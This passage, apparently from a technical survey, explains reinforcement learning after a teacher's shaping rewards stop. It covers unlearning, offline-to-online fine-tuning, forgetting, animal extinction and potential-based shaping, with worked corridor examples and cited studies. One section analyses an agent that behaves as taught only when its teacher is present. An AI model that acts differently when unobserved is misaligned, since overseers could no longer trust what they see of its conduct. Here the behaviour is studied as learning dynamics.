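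Some behaviour never comes back because only the teacher rewarded it. Without the reward of 1 at G, every correct value in the corridor would be zero after the teacher stops, and the agent would have no lasting reason to go anywhere. The same happens to taught behaviour that slightly lowers the task return. An agent that has learned to wait in B for one step, to let somebody pass, gets its task reward one step later, so waiting is worth 0.9 and going straight on is worth 1. The agent stops waiting as its estimates become accurate, and more exploration would only make this happen sooner.

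### Overestimates that have nothing to do with a teacher

In reinforcement learning, "overestimation" usually refers to a different problem. The Q-learning rule uses the largest estimate in the next state, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, the larger estimate is +0.1 three times out of four. It therefore averages +0.05, even though each estimate is right on average.

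This bias requires noise and at least two actions to choose from, and it can occur without a teacher. The overestimate after a teacher withdraws can occur even without noise or a choice of actions. In the example of the agent with a single action and steady praise, the estimate of 10 was exactly right until the praise stopped.

A common remedy for the noise is to train several sets of estimates and use the lower of two. For example, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) trained ten sets in *ANCHOR* and used the lower of two picked at random. This does little about missing praise, because every set learned from the same rewards. In the corridor, ten separate tables would all contain 2.8 for moving right in A.

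### Neural networks and the change from stored data to live experience

Most current systems keep their estimates in a neural network, where correcting one estimate also changes others. Many also store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, a technique called replay. Stored steps that include the teacher's rewards can keep inflating the estimates after the teacher has left. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that existing theory gives little direct guidance on how changing shaping rewards interact with networks, replay and estimates built on other estimates.

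The closest experiments are on offline-to-online learning, in which an agent first trains on a fixed record of past experience and then continues by acting for itself. The task reward stays the same throughout, so these studies don't test what happens when a teacher stops. They do show what happens when an agent with a good policy and badly scaled return estimates keeps learning.

The agent often gets worse at first. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), continued training with a method called IQL sharply reduced the performance of a simulated hopping robot, which later recovered and was better after a million steps than at the start. Recovery can be much quicker. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, over 24 runs, agents took a median of 12,000 steps and a maximum of 38,000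 to regain their earlier level.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced such a drop in performance to the scale of the estimates. They studied conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimates of actions missing from the record so that the agent doesn't trust untested moves. The resulting estimates were far below the true returns. When the agent started to act for itself, its performance fell, then recovered while the estimates rose to the true range.

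The proposed explanation is that the agent underestimates the value of the action it has learned, so worse actions look better. Suppose the learned action is worth 1 but the agent estimates it at 0.2. If the agent tries an action worth 0.4, that action appears twice as good, and the agent switches to it.

Nakamoto and colleagues therefore calibrated the estimates during the initial training. Calibration means that, in every recorded state, the average estimate for the learned policy's actions is at least the true value of a weaker reference policy, which in practice is the policy that produced the recorded data. CQL pushes an estimate down without limit, whereas Cal-QL stops once the estimate reaches the reference value. The change takes one line of code. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks. This is stronger evidence than the fact that recovery and rescaling happened at the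 same time, because the researchers changed the scale and the results improved.

Calibration was not enough when the agent could no longer learn from the old record. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to operate a microwave, a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet. The success rates of CQL and IQL fell almost to zero and did not recover. Cal-QL's success rate also fell, then recovered, but hardly improved on its starting level.

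The prediction errors on the agent's new experience stayed small throughout, while those on the old data grew. Zhou and colleagues describe a "downward spiral" in which the agent evaluates its new steps using estimates for unfamiliar actions. Those estimates are too low, so the estimates it learns for the new steps are too low as well. In the corridor, an old error at A spread in the same way to the estimates for moving left from B, but it made them too high.

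Their remedy was to let the pretrained agent act for 5,000 steps without changing its policy, then start learning with that experience already stored. On its own, this would backfire in the corridor, because experience of the taught route corrects only the estimates for moving right. With enough of it, the estimate for moving right falls to 1 in B and 1.368 in A, while both estimates for moving left stay at 1.52. Once the agent could choose, it would go left in both cells. Correcting the familiar moves first is safe when the untested ones are underrated, but after the teacher stops they are overrated, so the agent also needs some experience of the wrong moves.

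*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second set of estimates for the new phase, much as the agent with two tables estimates the task's return separately. Estimates that start from random numbers often disrupt the policy early on, so the method trains the second set before the new phase begins. An agent that stops using its teacher's table would face a similar risk if its task table were still mostly empty.

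Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, testing 63 combinations of task, record and initial training method. They predicted that an agent should stay close to its pretrained policy when that policy performs better than the record, and keep learning from the record when it performs worse. The results agreed with this prediction in 45 cases and showed the opposite in 3. In a typical case where the policy was worse than the record, learning without the record made the estimates for the old data diverge within the first 100,000 steps. When the policy was better than the record, the estimates did not diverge, and their peak errors were about a tenth as large.

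Li and colleagues also tried using the learned estimates instead of measured returns to decide which of the two was better. Correct predictions dropped from 71% to 51%, and opposite results rose from 5% to 30%. Value estimates can evidently be a poor guide to how well an agent performs, even before anyone changes how it learns.

Cho and colleagues provide the strongest reason not to blame every early collapse on the estimates. They compared several methods on six robot tasks without access to the old record and measured how far the success rate fell from its starting level within the first 100,000 steps. Cal-QL started at an average success rate of 44% and fell by 34.5 percentage points at its lowest. The method of Zhou and colleagues started at 45% and fell by 36.7 points. When they also penalised the critic, the network that stores the estimates, for moving away from its pretrained values,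 the estimates changed more slowly, but the collapses continued. Sudden changes in the estimates did not reliably predict when a collapse would happen, and neither did a mistaken preference for new actions over old ones. That analysis covered four tasks with three runs each, and Cho and colleagues do not rule out the critic as a contributing cause.

A policy can also deteriorate for reasons other than overestimated returns. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied agents trained partly by imitating the actions in their data. Once the old data was gone, the agents imitated their own recent, narrower experience, which quickly erased the pretrained behaviour. Freezing the part of the agent that held this behaviour prevented the loss while allowing the return estimates to keep improving.

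Cho and colleagues also protected the policy by penalising it for departing from the pretrained one. They reduced the penalty to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps, depending on the task. The starting success rate was 46%, and the average drop from it shrank to 11.7 points. However, they had tuned the settings for each task, and the penalty helped little where the pretrained policy was poor. On the kitchen task where CQL and IQL had failed, the success rate fell by 6 points, compared with 68 for both Cal-QL and the method of Zhou and colleagues.

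## Unlearning, extinction, forgetting and dependence on the teacher

A taught behaviour can disappear after the teacher leaves even if the agent's estimates were never wrong. The agent may have relied on the teacher's guidance, or later training on other tasks may have overwritten what it had learned. An observer who sees only that the behaviour has gone can't tell these failures from unlearning, but each needs a different remedy. In psychology, extinction is the decline in an animal's responses after a reward ends.

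| Name | Cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The agent learns from missing reward | End the teacher's rewards. The behaviour lasts if learning is off and fails if learning is on |
| Forgetting | The agent trains on other things | Keep the old task and its rewards as they were, train on other tasks, then switch learning off and test the old task |
| Dependence | The agent used the teacher as a cue | Switch learning off and remove the teacher. The behaviour fails at once |
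| Extinction | Reward ends; the term leaves the mechanism open | Stop the reward and count the animal's responses |

The agent in the two-cell corridor passes the test for dependence, since it keeps taking the shortest route if learning is turned off when the teacher stops. If learning stays on, the agent turns back during its second trip. A program could confirm that the missing reward is the cause by continuing to give the teacher's +1 and −1 after the person leaves. The agent would then keep walking straight to G.

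Because nobody can switch off learning in a rat, "extinction" describes only the animal's observed behavior. Researchers need further experiments to find out what the rat still knows.

### Following the teacher

Hot and cold signals can guide an agent without rewarding it. Suppose an agent in the 20-cell corridor repeats its last move after "warmer", reverses it after "colder", and moves at random when it gets no signal. From cell 1 it reaches G in 21 steps on average, one more than the shortest route. When the teacher stops, it needs 420 on average, as many as an agent that never had a teacher. This slowdown comes from losing the signals rather than from unlearning, because the agent never learned anything about the corridor.

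Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of dependence in a neural network. Their agent had to reach a goal somewhere in a set of connected rooms, but could see only its immediate surroundings. A second agent, the teacher, knew where the goal was and went straight there. The teacher ignored the learner, whose only reward came from the task.

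The learner discovered that following the teacher led to the goal, so it looked for the teacher, got as close as it could and followed. This worked even in a new layout of nine rooms, without further training. When Borsa and colleagues took the teacher away, however, the learner went only to goals it could see. Otherwise it stayed in its starting room, apparently waiting for the teacher, although it had crossed the same rooms before.

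This teacher had never given a reward, so the agent lost none when the teacher left. The agent simply hadn't needed to remember the rooms. Switching learning off protects the agent in the two-cell corridor, but it would have kept this agent in its starting room permanently.

Borsa and colleagues made the agent independent of the teacher by hiding the teacher at random during training. The probability of hiding the teacher was 0.25 at first, rose to 0.5 after 250,000 steps, then to 0.75 and finally to 1. By the end, the agent could find goals alone. It had also trained for longer, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice rather than the gradual schedule.

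### Forgetting old tasks, and keeping old habits

Training a neural network on one task also changes what it does on others, so it can forget what it learned earlier. A Q-learning table doesn't have this problem, because practice in other states doesn't change its old entries.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in language models they trained by reinforcement learning to fix software bugs. A model received a reward of 1 if its fix passed the task's tests. Once it had solved a task in all eight attempts in a group, they retired the task from training. By training step 350, they had retired 44% of the 7,500 tasks for the smaller of two models, which has about 4 billion weights.

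They then froze saved copies of the model from steps 350 and 500 and scored both on 900 of the retired tasks. The average reward fell by 0.10 to 0.12 in each of the three task collections, from around 0.95 to 0.85. The reward still came from the same tests and no teacher had left, so this was forgetting, not unlearning.

Some of the loss came from malformed or cut-off output. In one collection, the number of attempts that ended this way rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, and each scored −1. Even if all 25 extra attempts would otherwise have succeeded, they account for only about 0.04 of the 0.10 loss.

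Between steps 250 and 450, the model's success rate on a separate benchmark fell by 13% in relative terms, while the training reward fell by 3%. The usual training figures showed little of the decline because Liu and colleagues counted every retired task as solved.

A model with 9 billion weights, trained on the same tasks, lost at most 0.013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep its old skills while it learned harder ones, but two models are too few to establish this. Even the smaller model doesn't always forget retired tasks. In another run, on different data, it performed no worse at step 250 on tasks retired long before than on recent ones.

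Replay, a common protection against forgetting, keeps training the network on old experience, so it can also preserve lessons that nobody wants any more. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated a robot that carried an object through one of two gaps in a wall. Several users, each a program with fixed preferences, took turns correcting it. The robot learned by imitating the corrections and received no reward. Half of each training batch came from the current session, a quarter from stored corrections from earlier sessions, and a quarter from the demonstrations that had first taught the robot its task.

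One user, H, then left, and the remaining users all preferred the other gap. Pathak and Krishna compared the robot with one that had never interacted with H. The figures show how much more often, in percentage points, the first robot still used H's gap.

| Rounds without H | H's corrections kept | H's corrections deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 |

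The other users' corrections removed most of the habit, but the stored ones preserved the rest. These averages come from only ten runs, though the difference after eight rounds was statistically significant (p = 0.02). But when no more than half of the remaining users opposed H's gap, the habit faded completely whether or not Pathak and Krishna deleted anything.

### What an animal still knows after extinction

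*There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* gives the example of a rat that has learned to run down a straight alley for food and gradually stops running when the food stops coming. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic account of such learning, uses almost the same rule as Q-learning. In this model, the animal stores the strength of the link between a signal and an outcome, and each trial changes that strength by a fraction of the prediction error. When the outcome no longer follows the signal, the strength falls to zero and the original lesson is gone, so extinction is a form of unlearning.

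*The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) describes three findings that contradict this. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns after a period of rest. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal experiences the outcome again without the signal. In renewal, it returns when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* reports that researchers have found renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, with rewards as well as unpleasant outcomes.

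A simple Q-learner shows neither spontaneous recovery nor reinstatement. Once a value estimate has fallen, time without training does not raise it, and neither does a free reward in another state. The agent can tell two places apart only if its state includes the place, in which case it must learn the behaviour separately in each.

Animals usually persist longer after rewards end if they had received them only some of the time, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. A Q-learner can do the opposite. Suppose one with α = 0.1 can take an action that ends the episode, and switches to another action once its estimate for the first falls below 0.1. If the action always brought a reward of 1, the estimate is 1 when rewards stop, and the agent switches after 22 unrewarded attempts. If the reward came half the time, the estimate is about 0.5, and the agent switches after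 16.

*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes an explanation based on the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. An animal that was always rewarded misses ten expected rewards in ten attempts, while one that was rewarded half the time needs 20 attempts to miss as many. *Avian Emotions* offers another explanation, which applies when attempts follow each other closely. An animal that was rewarded only occasionally has already learned to respond just after an unrewarded attempt, so extinction changes less for it. According to frustration theory, which *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* mentions, such an animal has learned to keep responding even when it expects to be frustrated.

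The effect may depend partly on the rate of reward over time. A 12-second signal that leads to food half the time provides as much food per second as a 24-second signal that always does. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports two experiments with mice that did not find the effect, and notes that earlier mouse studies had not controlled for this rate.

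Gershman and colleagues explain why responses return by treating extinction as new learning about a changed situation. In their model, the animal keeps a separate association for each situation it has inferred, and estimates which situation it is in. A prediction error can either weaken the existing association or lead the animal to infer a new situation and start a new association, leaving the old one intact. Large, persistent errors make a new association more likely.

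The model explains spontaneous recovery by weighting past trials according to their age. Before the animal sees new evidence, each past trial adds weight to the situation it belongs to, in proportion to 1 divided by the time since that trial. Suppose an animal has one training trial on day 0 and one extinction trial on day 10, and no new situation is possible. On day 11, the training situation has a weight of 1/11 and the extinction situation has a weight of 1, so the probability of the training situation is 8%. By day 40, the weights are 1/40 and 1/30, and that probability has risen to 43%. The animal's expectation of the outcome rises with it, even though there have been no further trials.

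In this example the probability can never exceed one half, and Gershman and colleagues say that recovery should never be complete in their model. They acknowledge a few reports of seemingly complete recovery, which the model cannot explain. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* offers a rival account that does not use separate situations. Instead, the place where extinction occurs comes to inhibit the response, and this inhibition decays with time. This account predicts less recovery if the later test happens elsewhere, a prediction that had apparently not been tested when the paper was written.

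If large errors make an animal start a new association, smaller or rarer ones should make it revise the old one. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this on rats that had learned to fear a tone that ended with an electric shock. The next day, every rat heard the tone 24 times. The standard group received no more shocks. The gradual group received five, at longer and longer intervals, and a "reverse" group received five at shorter and shorter intervals. No group received shocks during the last nine tones.

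One experiment tested for fear 30 days later. In another, new rats received two shocks without the tone the day after extinction and were tested a day later. The figures are the percentage of the tone that the rats spent freezing.

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction, second experiment | After two more shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
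| Reverse | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

Fear returned less in the gradual group, although the reverse group had received as many shocks. The difference was significant in both experiments, with 8 to 16 rats in each group. In the first experiment, however, the gradual group froze more than the standard group on the day after extinction.

These rats learned from shocks, but Gershman and colleagues cite a study in which gradually reducing a reward also slowed relearning. This matters for a teacher who wants a behaviour to last, because withdrawing rewards gradually may erase the lesson more thoroughly than stopping at once, at least when nothing else rewards the behaviour.

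### Behaving as taught only when the teacher is there

An agent that can tell whether its teacher is present may learn two different behaviours. An example is the earlier case of a teacher who wants the agent in the two-cell corridor to wait in B for one step. Here the teacher is present on only some trips, and on those trips praises the first wait with a reward of 1. The agent's state includes whether the teacher is present and whether the agent has already waited.

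| Teacher | Value of waiting in B | Value of moving right at once |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 1 |
| Absent | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 |

The agent learns to wait when the teacher is there and to go straight on when the teacher is away. All four estimates are correct, so the teacher's absence causes no prediction error and further learning changes nothing. A teacher who checked the agent in person would see it wait on every trip.

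Of the four notions, dependence fits this agent. Even with learning off, it stops waiting on the first trip without the teacher and resumes when the teacher returns. The agent that Borsa and colleagues trained in connected rooms couldn't find distant goals by itself, whereas this agent can wait alone but has no reason to. A dummy teacher that stood still and gave no praise would be enough to make this agent wait, while the other agent would also need to see the teacher move towards the goal.

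An agent can also develop this dependence through unlearning. If it starts by waiting on every trip, the missing praise lowers its estimates only for trips without the teacher. Its estimates for trips with the teacher stay high, so it keeps waiting on those trips.

Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, observed a similar pattern in a neural network trained by Q-learning. Their agent used camera images to find its way through a T-shaped maze. For 300 trials under red light, it received a large reward at the end of the left arm. For the next 300, the light was white and the large reward was gone. The light then turned red again, still without the large reward.

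Agents that could store 5,000 steps for replay went back to preferring the left arm under red light, but agents that could store only 150 did not. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, which used the same type of network, also found that disabling replay prevented the old behaviour from returning, and concludes that replay stabilised that behaviour during extinction. Neither study involved a teacher, but a network that can learn to treat red and white light differently could presumably also learn to behave differently when a teacher is present and when it is absent.

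Borsa and colleagues ended their agent's dependence on the teacher by making it practise alone, which worked because the task rewarded it for finding the goal. Practising alone would not help the agent in the corridor, because without praise it earns more by going straight on. Hiding whether the teacher is watching would help. If the teacher watches a random share p of trips and praises waiting only on those, waiting is worth p + 0.9 on average, while moving right at once is still worth 1. The agent then waits on every trip as long as p is above 0.1. If the teacher stops watching altogether, p becomes 0 and the agent unlearns waiting.

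## Potential-based shaping and the limits of its guarantee

Some hot and cold signals, however strong, can never change which behaviour is best for a task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* for rewards based on a potential, a number that a designer gives to each state, such as its closeness to the goal. The result compares an agent that always receives these rewards with one that never does. An agent that receives them for a while and then loses them fits neither case, and it can still unlearn the best behaviour.

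### A reward for changes in potential

The usual symbol for the potential of state s is Φ(s), with the Greek letter phi. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives the shaping reward

F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. This is a change signal with one refinement, which is that the new potential counts at a discount, like everything else that lies one step ahead.

In the corridor of 20 cells, the potential could be the cell number divided by 20, with zero at G. An agent that shuttles between cells 20 and 19 then receives 0.9 × 0.95 − 1 = −0.145 for moving left and 0.9 × 1 − 0.95 = −0.05 for moving back. If it goes on for ever, these rewards have a return of

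(−0.145 − 0.9 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.9²) = −1

Stepping from cell 20 into G also brings a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1. The agent gets the same reward from the teacher either way, so it finishes to collect the task reward of 1.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The same thing happens on every path through every task. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of its first three shaping rewards is

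[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel, so the sum telescopes. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent did in between.

In a task without an end, the first of these two terms shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential has an upper and lower limit. In a task with an end, the designer has to make it zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The correct values with shaping are therefore

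shaped Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of shaping reward may make a worse policy look best. Other kinds can still work. The teacher who gave +1 for each move right and −1 for each move left in the two-cell corridor wasn't using a potential, and moving right remained the best policy. But that teacher had to know the corridor's layout to be sure of this. A designer who uses a potential can be wrong about the whole task without changing the best policy.

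### Zero potential at the end

If an episode can end in more than one state, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can mislead the agent. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first brings a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second brings no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. The agent chooses from a state with zero potential. At γ = 0.9, the first is worth 100 + 9 = 109 with shaping and the second is worth 900, so the agent wrongly chooses the second. It does so at any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

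The solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends, so that the last step cancels everything the agent has gained from rising potential. This includes episodes that end at a time limit. The state in which time runs out counts as final for that episode, but keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have the same misleading potentials.

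Oddly, the shaping reward is often negative, a "colder" signal, as the agent reaches its goal. Entering G from cell 20 gives a shaping reward of −1, which cancels the task reward. The agent still enters G, because moving left from cell 20 gives a lower long-run return.

### Shaping rewards as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler way to get the same effect. It compares two Q-learning agents that go through the same experiences. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with each Q-value higher by Φ(s). The paper proves that this difference stays exactly Φ(s) throughout learning.

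The proof goes one step at a time. If the tables differ by Φ so far, the first agent's prediction error on the next step is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a)

The second agent has no shaping reward, but its estimates in s' are higher by Φ(s') and its estimate for the step is higher by Φ(s). Its error is

r + γ[max Q(s',·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same terms in a different order, so both agents change their estimates by the same amount, and the difference between the tables remains Φ.

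The two-cell corridor shows the effect after a single trip. Let the potential be 1 in B and 0 in A and G, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. An agent with shaping rewards that starts from zero ends the trip with an estimate of 0.45 for moving right in A. An agent without shaping rewards that starts with estimates of 1 in B and 0 in A ends with the same value. An agent with neither still has an estimate of 0 there, because the task reward doesn't affect estimates in A until the second trip. Both assisted agents are still undecided in B, because the step into G was worth exactly what they had estimated and so taught them nothing.

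The two agents also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. The ε-greedy rule does this, and so does the softmax rule, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. Under a rule that depended on the absolute size of the estimates, the agents would behave differently. Wiewiora says the result extends to Sarsa and to learners with eligibility traces, and recommends that anyone who stores the estimates in a table start the table at Φ instead of changing the reward. The teacher then contributes only before learning starts, so there is no shaping reward to withdraw later.

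### What happens when the potential is withdrawn

Many designers give the shaping rewards anyway, particularly when a neural network holds the estimates, because its starting values are hard to set. If they later stop giving them, the agent's first error on each move is −F(s,s'), by the same reasoning as for any other teacher's reward. Wiewiora doesn't discuss withdrawal, so the figures here come from applying the Q-learning rule by hand to the two-cell corridor, with the same potential of 1 in B and 0 elsewhere.

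| Move | Correct value | Settled with shaping | After one trip without it | Settled value plus Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Left in A | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Right in B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Left in B | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.81 |

When the shaping reward is withdrawn, the agent ranks every move correctly, and if it stopped learning it would always walk straight to G. But it keeps learning. On the next step it moves right from A into B, where its best estimate is 0 instead of 1. The shaping reward of 0.9 used to make up for that low estimate, but without it the step appears to be worth nothing. With α = 0.5, the estimate for moving right in A falls from 0.9 to 0.45, below the 0.81 for moving left, so the agent now wrongly prefers to move left.

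The agent completes this first trip, then walks into the wall 12 times at the start of the second. Each bump lowers the estimate for moving left by 5%, until it drops below 0.45. After that the agent always takes the shortest route. A lower learning rate only delays the bumps. At α = 0.05, the agent makes three perfect trips and walks into the wall on the fourth.

These errors have the opposite sign from those left by a teacher's praise. The agent in B expects too little, because shaping lowered its estimates by Φ. If the potential were instead minus the distance to the goal, with −2 in A and −1 in B, the estimates would be left 2 too high in A and 1 too high in B. The first step without shaping would still put the moves in A in the wrong order. The damage comes from the difference in potential between successive states, because an update carries the error in s' over to one action in s and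 leaves the other actions there unchanged.

One potential avoids the problem. If Φ(s) is the correct value of the best action in s, which is 0.9 in A and 1 in B, then the task and shaping rewards add up to zero for the best move and to less than zero for any other. When the shaping stops, the step from A to B still has an error of zero, and the step into G turns out better than estimated because it no longer carries a shaping reward of −1. The agent's ranking of moves in the corridor therefore never changes. But a designer who knew these values could give the agent the finished policy instead.

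For any other potential, the program can repair the table by adding Φ(s) to every estimate in each state s when the shaping rewards stop. This gives the correct values, as the last column shows. The repair also works if the estimates haven't settled. By Wiewiora's theorem, the corrected table is the one that an agent whose estimates started at Φ would have after the same experiences without shaping rewards. The agent therefore has no effects of the teacher's rewards left to unlearn.

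The program must make this correction before the next update, and it needs the potential to do so. With a neural network, it could add Φ(s) to the network's output from then on, but it would also need to remove the shaping rewards from any stored steps it replays. If a person calls "warmer" and "colder" by feel, the program has no potential to add back.

### When shaping slows learning down

The theorem does not guarantee fast learning. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. A potential acts like a set of starting estimates, so a badly chosen one can cause the same delay.

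Müller and Kudenko worked out when a "warmer" signal encourages a move the agent has just tried for the first time. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only when the task reward and shaping reward add up to more than (1 − γ)Q₀. At γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, this threshold is 0.05, so a shaping reward of 0.03 for a good move would lower the agent's estimate of it if the task reward were zero.

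Their remedy is to add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except final ones, which adds b to every shaping reward except the last in an episode. Setting b to (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the task reward for an ordinary step, gives the first update the same sign as the original shaping reward.

They tested this on a square grid with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, agents with the matching shift learned the best route quickly, while agents with the other shifts tested had not learned it after 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift worked in some runs and failed completely in others. With γ = 0.95 and estimates that start at zero, the shift lowers the potential by 20 everywhere except at the end of an episode. The final step therefore earns an extra 20, even if the episode ends because the agent has used up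 its 250 steps. Some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

The shift b also affected how well agents with neural networks learned, although in theory the best policy is the same for every value of b. In a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per step, agents learned faster than without shaping when b was zero or negative, and hardly learned at all when it was positive. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, agents solved the problem reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and did best with b = 1.

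A large shift would also make withdrawal more harmful. Lowering the potential by 20 everywhere raises the agent's estimates by 20, and they would all be wrong once the shaping stopped. Adding the potential back to the estimates would correct them too.

A second difficulty arises when the potential rises in small steps. In the corridor of 20 cells, the step from 19 to 20 leads towards the goal, but its shaping reward is −0.05. The discount removes a tenth of the new potential, which is more than the agent gained by moving. Correct steps earn a positive shaping reward in the first eight cells, none in cell 9 and a negative one from cell 10 onwards. Müller and Kudenko avoided this by making the potential grow exponentially. At γ = 0.9, each cell's potential must be more than 11.1% above the last one's for a correct step to earn a positive shaping reward.

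### Potentials that change during learning

A teacher may want to revise the potential as the agent improves or as better information comes in. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each potential is the one that applied when the agent arrived in the state:

F = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t)

Here t is the time the agent reached s and t' the time it reached s'. The sum still telescopes, because the agent gives up the same value on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. Devlin and Kudenko argue that an agent can settle on a policy while its potential is still changing, which some researchers had thought impossible. Their demonstrations used random potentials that never stopped changing.

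The teacher could therefore withdraw by reducing the potential to zero in every state without changing the best policy. However, the correct shaped value of an action is Q(s,a) − Φ(s,t), where Φ(s,t) is the current potential of the state. When the potential changes, the correct values change immediately, but the agent's table still holds the old ones. If the potential of B drops from 1 to 0 between two trips through the two-cell corridor, the agent has the same table and receives the same rewards as after an abrupt withdrawal, and it walks into the wall 12 times.

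Devlin and Kudenko show that an agent whose potential changes can temporarily rank the actions in a state differently from an unshaped agent that starts from the original potential. They regard this as affecting the agent's exploration but not its goals. But once a robot has finished training and is in use, a temporary change of ranking is the failure its user would notice. The correction is the same as before, except that the program has to make it every time the potential changes, by adding the old potential minus the new one to each estimate.

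Replay complicates this further. According to Bahrpeyma, a program that recomputes the shaping reward of a stored step must use the current potential for both states, because the terms no longer cancel if it updates only the second. Updating both is sound at that moment, but the agent faces a new problem each time the potential changes. Bahrpeyma also warns against applying the theorem to a potential that depends on what the agent has learned. The guarantee then covers a larger problem, whose states include the learner's condition, and doesn't carry over to the original task. A human teacher who becomes stricter as the agent improves creates such a signal.

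### Turning any advice into a potential

Most advice concerns actions, such as "go right here", and is hard to express as a potential that depends only on the state. Even a potential that depends on both state and action can fail to convey the advice. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one of these states to the other, the difference in potential is zero (ignoring the discount), so the action earns no shaping reward.

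They therefore proposed to learn the potential from the advice. The teacher gives any reward R†(s,a), and the agent keeps a second table, Φ(s,a), in which it estimates the return from the negative of that reward. After each step it applies

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β[−R†(s,a) + γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)]

where β is a learning rate and a' is the next action. The main table learns from the task reward plus γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a), using the latest potential for the new state and the earlier one for the old. Once the second table has settled, this difference equals R†(s,a) on average, so the agent receives what the teacher meant to give.

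Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method never changes the best policy if the second table starts at zero. They tried it on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with a reward in the far corner and advice worth 1 for each move right or down. An agent that added the advice directly to its reward got worse over 100 episodes, because it found a loop that gave more reward than finishing. An agent using their method learned much faster than one without advice. It also did best in a pole-balancing task, balancing the pole reliably after 30 episodes.

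The two claims can't both be true in general. If the agent ends up receiving whatever reward the teacher chooses, some teachers will change the best policy. Suppose a teacher in the two-cell corridor gives 1 whenever the agent bumps into the wall in A. With γ = 0.9, the potential for that action settles at −10, and the shaping reward for each further bump is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. An agent that keeps bumping into the wall has a return of 10, so it never goes to G.

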